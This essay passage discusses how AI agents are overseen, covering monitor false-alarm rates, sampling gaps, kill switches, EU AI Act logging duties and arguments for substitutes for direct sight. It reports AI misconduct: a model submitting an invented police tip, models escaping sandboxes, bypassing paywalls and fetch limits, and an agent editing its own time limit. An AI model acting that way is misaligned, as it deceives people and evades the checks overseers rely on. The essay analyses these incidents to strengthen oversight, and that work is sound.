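| Share of alarms that are real | 67% | 2% |

The monitor is equally accurate in both columns. But when dangerous actions are rare, false alarms on even a small percentage of harmless actions far outnumber the real alarms. For half of the alarms in the second column to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.008%, roughly fifty times lower than it is.

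In auto mode, 4,000 false alarms in a million actions are tolerable because each usually leads to just one retry by the agent. A person who spent a minute on every alarm would work for 68 hours to find 83 dangerous actions. They would be right to dismiss most of the alarms, which invites approval fatigue.

In a test where a fifth of the runs failed, CURA raised 30 real alarms and 19 false ones, so 61% of its alarms were real. If only 1 run in 100 failed and CURA's error rates stayed the same, about 6% of its alarms would be real.

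Auto mode's second stage, a more careful check, reduces the false alarms in the right-hand column from about 85,000 to 4,000, but it also discards ten real alarms. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed action could do. It almost certainly is for an agent that can only edit a test copy of the shop. If the agent can empty the shop's bank account, the owner might prefer to stop it more often.

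Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that look for flaws in training environments, the practice tasks the company uses to train its models. By spring 2026, the monitors were raising flags faster than people could handle them. In some cases, reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic has since been tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

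### A false police tip and a 72-day delay

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved killing to the Philadelphia police. An automated test had it make up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and one page had a form for tips about the case. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description", although the page contained no description.

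Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28, 72 days after Claude submitted it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them the following week. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

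The harness had recorded the action, but nothing that read the record in July raised an alarm. Anthropic's August post offers a likely explanation. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for the rest it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling limits even an excellent monitor:

*chance of catching an action = share of transcripts reviewed × (1 − miss rate)*

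A company that reviews one transcript in 20, using a monitor that misses 17% of dangerous actions, will catch about 4% of those actions. Sampling can still show whether a problem is common, but it is a poor way to find a single false tip.

The instructions were also incomplete. They barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving personal details or making destructive submissions. But according to Anthropic's explanation, which Bot Mutiny quotes, they "did not rule out form submissions". A monitor that only checked the submission against this list might have allowed it. A behavioral alarm probably wouldn't have triggered either, since filling in a short form involves little struggle. A model that read both the page and the tip could have noticed that the page didn't describe anyone.

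Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the tip on October 9 along with other cases. It groups them into four kinds:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching web pages.

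Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal impact and were much less serious than the earlier break-ins. It switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitors "reliably catch behaviors like these".

### Halting a run within 35 seconds

Once an alarm has sounded, someone or something still has to stop the agent. The total delay has three parts:

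*time to stop = time to detect + time to decide + time to halt*

OpenAI has concentrated on the last part. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes the company's precautions from training to public release. *Control Room* explains the system of the same name, which connects to every job in OpenAI's research infrastructure that runs a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

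In September, an internal OpenAI research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of internet addresses, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. This gave the company a practical reason to build something reliable, and it designed Control Room to keep working when other systems break down. If Control Room itself goes down, the models' output stops.

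Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on the work. The runs in which Claude broke into other systems lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a halt this fast would have prevented most of the activity if a monitor had raised the alarm early. But a script that sends two refunds per second would finish all 60 of the shop's refunds in 30 seconds. Halting the model's output also doesn't necessarily stop a script already running or cancel a job the agent has scheduled for later.

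The 35 seconds also start only after someone or something has decided to intervene. In the Philadelphia case, detection alone took 72 days, and a faster halt would have made no difference. When even a short delay is too long, the check has to come before the action, as it does in auto mode. Anthropic's newer monitor for evaluations also works this way. When it detects an attempt to escape the test environment, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person.

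## What the law requires an overseer to see, and the case for substitutes

The European Union's AI Act has no equivalent of a line-of-sight rule. It requires companies that make "high-risk" AI systems to build in logging and ways for people to oversee them, and it requires organizations that use those systems to assign someone to oversee them. These duties begin in December 2027 at the earliest and would not usually cover an agent that edits code or sends refunds.

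Under the Act, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market is the "provider", and the organization that uses it is the "deployer". For an agent that sorts job applications, the provider is the software company and the deployer is the employer.

### Logs and oversight in the AI Act

*Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, track it after it is sold, and monitor it in use.

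Article 12 specifies what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match a face against a database. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems must decide for themselves which events matter. The article does not mention the arguments of tool calls, and it does not require anyone to keep the log where the agent can't change it.

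*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough to comply when people and AI share the work. Many serious failures come from unclear delegation or from how people carry out their oversight, and such a log does not record either. In the hiring example, it might show that a manager approved a rejection but not what the manager had seen.

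Providers and deployers must both keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, a law firm's copy of the text, sets out the provider's duty, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's. Copilot Studio's default of seven days would be far too short. But the duty covers only logs that the AI system generates, so it excludes a payment company's records, which are closer to the effects.

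The European Commission's *Article 14* requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. "As appropriate and proportionate", the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it and detect anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
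- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

The drone rule requires someone to watch throughout the flight. Article 14 requires only that an overseer be able to monitor the system, so a provider could comply without anyone watching continuously. The article prescribes a particular check only for remote biometric identification. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

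Article 14's provision on automation bias is weak because overseers who are aware of the bias can still miss errors. The programmers whom Dissanayake and colleagues tested were also warned, and they still left most silent defects unfixed. Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch.

Article 26 also requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Deployers must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

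### When the duties start, and for which agents

The Digital Omnibus on AI (European Union, 2026), a regulation that amends the Act, postponed these duties. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 or 26.

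Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. An employer that bought a hiring agent in mid-2027 might therefore never have to meet the new requirements. That will depend largely on whether replacing the model inside an agent counts as a significant change.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and are still developing the rest. Once those exist, a system that follows them will be presumed to comply with the law. Until then, developers can turn to unfinished voluntary work such as the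 OpenTelemetry conventions or the Internet Engineering Task Force's draft on agent identity.

The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the definition of an AI system covers them, but the high-risk duties apply only to agents that qualify as high-risk. The Commission describes its thinking about agents as preliminary.

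In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. According to a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, the classification depends on a system's intended purpose, and human supervision does not take a system out of the high-risk category. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) adds that linked systems count as one if each influences a decision. An agent that merely gathered information about job applicants for another program to rank would therefore be part of a high-risk system. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that general-purpose agent platforms also fall within the high-risk rules unless their documentation, marketing and contracts consistently exclude high-risk uses.

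The online shop's agent changes a delivery price and refunds customers. Neither is a listed use, so the owner would have no duty under these articles to log or supervise it. The classification depends mostly on a system's purpose and little on what it can access, so an agent with full access to a company's bank account could face lighter record-keeping duties than one that sorts résumés. People who use an agent privately are not deployers under the definition reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*.

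### Who can see what

Even a complete set of records would be spread among several parties. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) explain that the company running an agent generally has access to everything the model produces. The company could also keep everything it receives, though it may choose not to in order to protect users' privacy. A service that the agent uses has access only to the requests that concern it. (The paper calls the company the deployer, but the AI Act uses that word for the company's customer.)

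| Party | What it can see | What it may be unable to see |
|---|---|---|
| User | The display, the self-report and the finished work | Steps the display omits, and effects on other people's systems |
| Employer | Its own systems' records, and any logs the vendor shares | Logs that stay with the vendor |
| Company running the agent | The model's outputs, and its inputs if the company keeps them | What other services do after accepting a request |
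| Website or service | The requests it receives and what became of them | The user's instructions, and whether an agent or a person sent the request |
| Regulator | Companies' reports, and records it demands | Anything nobody recorded or reported |

The model's developer may run the agent itself, or it may have released the model for others to download, in which case it may see nothing of what the agent does.

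The 2026 amendments give the AI Office, part of the European Commission, sole authority over most AI systems built by the same company that developed the underlying model. The Office can order companies to give it access to those systems and to retain data, and it can inspect their premises and copy their records.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, where these affected the EU and what they have changed in response. It wants information on reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter, three civil society groups and several politicians and researchers objected that the most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them.

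### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Chan and colleagues define visibility as information about "where, why, how, and by whom" people use AI agents. This is broader than perceptual access, because it is meant to help regulators and society as well as the person supervising a run. They assess three ways to increase it:

- **Agent identifiers** show whether an agent is involved in an interaction, and which one. An agent could attach an ID to each request it sends to a service.
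- **Real-time monitoring** analyzes an agent's activity as it happens.
- **Activity logs** preserve a record for later investigation.

An identifier would show whether the owner or the agent sent the 60 refunds, which the payment company's records list only as coming from the shop's account. Identifiers could also help with agents that create other agents. Chan and colleagues point out that stopping an agent may require stopping the others it has started, and that there was no established way to tell when it had started any.

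Their example of a hiring agent shows why supervising individual runs isn't always enough. The agent screens résumés, interviews candidates, chooses whom to hire and later assesses how well they perform. If the agent is slightly biased, each decision might look reasonable to the manager who reviews it, and the bias might be noticeable only when someone compares thousands of decisions across many companies.

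Visibility has drawbacks, however, and Chan and colleagues do not recommend introducing their measures immediately. They call for more work on how the measures would affect privacy and the concentration of power. Both concerns apply even to the shop. A vendor that kept full logs for thousands of shops would hold their customers' names and purchases, and would know which shops were growing and what they charged. If services accepted only agents with recognized identifiers, whoever issued the identifiers could shut a business out. Leaving each record with the party that already has it, and giving investigators access only after an incident, would reduce both risks but make patterns across companies harder to find.

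Parts of all three measures now exist. The AI Act has required limited identification since August 2, 2026. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, providers must design interactive systems so that people know from the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. An agent that communicates only with another machine need not give this notice, so the payment company would not receive one. Real-time monitoring is spreading mainly because developers have chosen to build it, as Anthropic did with auto mode and OpenAI with Control Room. The AI Act will require activity logs for high-risk systems when its duties for those systems start.

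### Observation as one of four conditions

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer from the research institute Data & Society, argue that putting a person in charge of an agent achieves little by itself. Effective oversight has four components:

1. **Knowledge** of what the system can do and how it tends to fail.
2. **Observation** of its actions, including intermediate steps and assumptions.
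3. **Control** over what it may do, such as limits on its tools and data.
4. **Intervention** in time to prevent or repair harm.

The last depends on the other three. Passi and Singh found that developers of the products they examined focus on intervention and sometimes control, partly because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what the agent has done.

An overseer can observe a system without being shown everything. In one cited case, a system of five cooperating agents answered a geography question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take an overseer half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

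Passi and Singh recommend displaying the few signals that would reveal a serious failure. They observed researchers in a biology laboratory testing whether agents could analyze videos of walking fruit flies. One task was to label whether a leg was on the ground or swinging forward at each moment. Before looking at the labels, the lead researcher checked a plot of the left and right legs. A walking fly alternates them, so if the two lines did not alternate, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

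The plot could not reveal every error. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. An agent that moved data between the two without adjusting for this could attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the plot would still look plausible. The researcher needed to know the software, as well as see the plot clearly, to think of checking for this error.

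### The argument for requiring sight

The case for requiring overseers to see what an agent is doing starts with the fact that intervention depends on observation. Passi and Singh point out that a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell when to press it. An undo button is also useless unless someone notices that there is something to undo.

Another task in the fly laboratory shows how a test of the outcome can fail. The agent had to compare how fast flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's data and then averaged across the group. Instead it used one fly's data to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the agent's answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

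Someone who prefers outcome tests could reply that this test was too easy. If a single fly has a one in five chance of being close enough to the average, the shortcut would pass on three separate groups of flies only once in 125 attempts (0.2³ = 0.008). This is a good reply for a benchmark, where the researchers already know the right answer, but in real research nobody knows it in advance, so a reader can judge the result only by the method behind it.

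Seeing what an agent does also protects against harms that nobody anticipated. A spending limit doesn't stop an agent from sending a false tip to the police, and the person who set the limit may never have imagined that the agent would send one. An overseer who sees the agent open the police department's form has at least a chance of recognizing the problem.

### The argument for substitutes

The opposing case is that a rule should require protection itself, because seeing an agent's actions often provides little of it. Reviewers with the full record missed about half of the wrong answers in web tasks, and Anthropic's testers let through most of the planted commands. A company could follow a rule to display every action and be hardly any safer.

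Such a requirement could also be unfair to the overseer. Passi and Singh warn that overseers can become "moral crumple zones", blamed for failures they had no realistic way to prevent. They conclude that developers and employers should improve the conditions for oversight, but the same warning also supports relying less on what the overseer can see.

Developers can limit what the agent can reach, make its actions reversible and test the results. These safeguards could replace some of the overseer's watching. The railroad rule on cameras and the FAA's proposed Part 108 both accept other protection in place of direct sight.

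A drone can harm people in only a few ways, mostly by hitting something, so a regulator can list the hazards and require a safeguard for each. That is harder for an agent with a browser and a command line, which can do almost anything a person can do at a computer. The comparison with drones is therefore weaker for such an agent, but it becomes more convincing as the agent's access shrinks. If the agent's only tool issues refunds on existing orders, the list of possible harms is short.

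A limit also has to be one the agent can't change. Passi and Singh describe an early test of The AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI. When its experiments ran past their time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

Of the three substitutes, only limiting the agent's access works when nobody notices anything. Someone has to detect a mistake before they can reverse it, and testing the result is itself a way of perceiving what the agent did. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what people should look at and when, and the answer differs for a code edit, a payment and a message.

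### A reversible code edit

Suppose the shop's agent enters the wrong delivery price in a separate copy of the software. The owner can restore the old version in seconds, and no customer has seen the mistake. Watching the agent type would add almost no protection. The owner could protect the shop with much less effort by limiting the agent to that copy, keeping the history of changes and testing the result before release.

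Once the owner publishes the change, the edit is still reversible but its effects are not. If 15 customers a day pay €3 too much and nobody notices for 30 days, the owner can correct the price immediately but then has to refund 450 people a total of €1,350. The cost depends on how long the error goes undetected:

*cost of an error ≈ harm per day × days until someone notices + cost of undoing it*

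The owner therefore needs to see something before release, but not necessarily the run. Two test orders, one for a light parcel and one for a heavy one, would show what customers will pay and reveal the second copy of the price, which the diff leaves out.

Tests work less well when the owner can't say in advance what the correct result should be. For a change to a complicated billing system, someone who understands the system should still read the code.

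### A payment

Refunds are harder to reverse, but limits work well on them because money is easy to count. The owner could allow refunds only on Norwegian orders since December 1, only to the card used for payment, and only up to €5 each. If 60 orders qualify and each can be refunded once, the agent can't pay out more than €300. The payment company should enforce these limits so that the agent can't change them.

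A simple calculation compares a spending limit with a person approving each action:

*expected loss = harmful attempts × share not stopped × loss per attempt*

Suppose that ten runs in a thousand go badly wrong, and that each would cost €2,000 without a limit. If an overseer stops 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did with the planted commands, the expected loss is 10 × 0.864 × €2,000 = €17,280. With a limit of €300 per run and no overseer, the loss is at most €3,000. An overseer would have to stop 85% of the bad runs to match that. Adding the overseer to the limit reduces the loss to at most €2,592, a further saving of no more than €408. The amounts are invented, and people may take more care with their own money than the testers did with planted commands.

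The limits would not stop a mistake that falls within them. The agent could refund €3 to customers who had paid the correct price, or stop after the first 50 orders and leave ten people without their refunds. The owner can find both errors by comparing the orders with the payment company's records. If the harness also holds the refunds for a day before sending them, the owner can make most of that comparison while the mistakes can still be corrected at no cost.

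For small refunds, these safeguards could reasonably replace live supervision. They could not replace the record, because the owner would have nothing to compare without the payment company's list. A payment large enough to damage the business should still wait for a person who can see the amount, the recipient and the reason.

### A message to a stranger

Suppose the agent can't find the new price and decides to email someone at the delivery company whom the owner has never met. Once that person has read the message, nobody can take it back. The result is also hard to check, since the owner may never learn whether the message offended or misled its reader.

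Limiting access still works, but it can keep an agent from doing its job. The owner could let the agent write only to addresses on an approved list, which excludes strangers. That is sensible for an agent that corrects prices, but it would prevent one that handles inquiries from new customers from answering them.

The AI Act's notice helps a little by giving the stranger some perceptual access too, since a reader who knows that a message comes from an agent may check its claims more carefully. But the notice doesn't correct false claims, and it is less clear how it would apply to an online form, which a machine receives and a person reads later. Claude Haiku 4.5 used such a form to send its invented tip to the Philadelphia police.

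The argument for showing the owner an action before it happens is strongest here. The harness can save the message as a draft until the owner has read it. The owner would need to see the source of each factual claim as well as the recipient and the full text, because the false tip read like something a witness might write. In the Philadelphia case, the claims had no source.

Even then the owner will miss some bad messages, as people did with the best of Hossain and colleagues' prompts. The harness should therefore block some destinations, such as emergency services and police tip lines, unless contacting them is part of the agent's job. For messages to other strangers, the owner could keep the number of drafts low enough to read each one properly. People typically spent 39 seconds on a prompt with a full log, so at that rate ten drafts a day would take about six and a half minutes.
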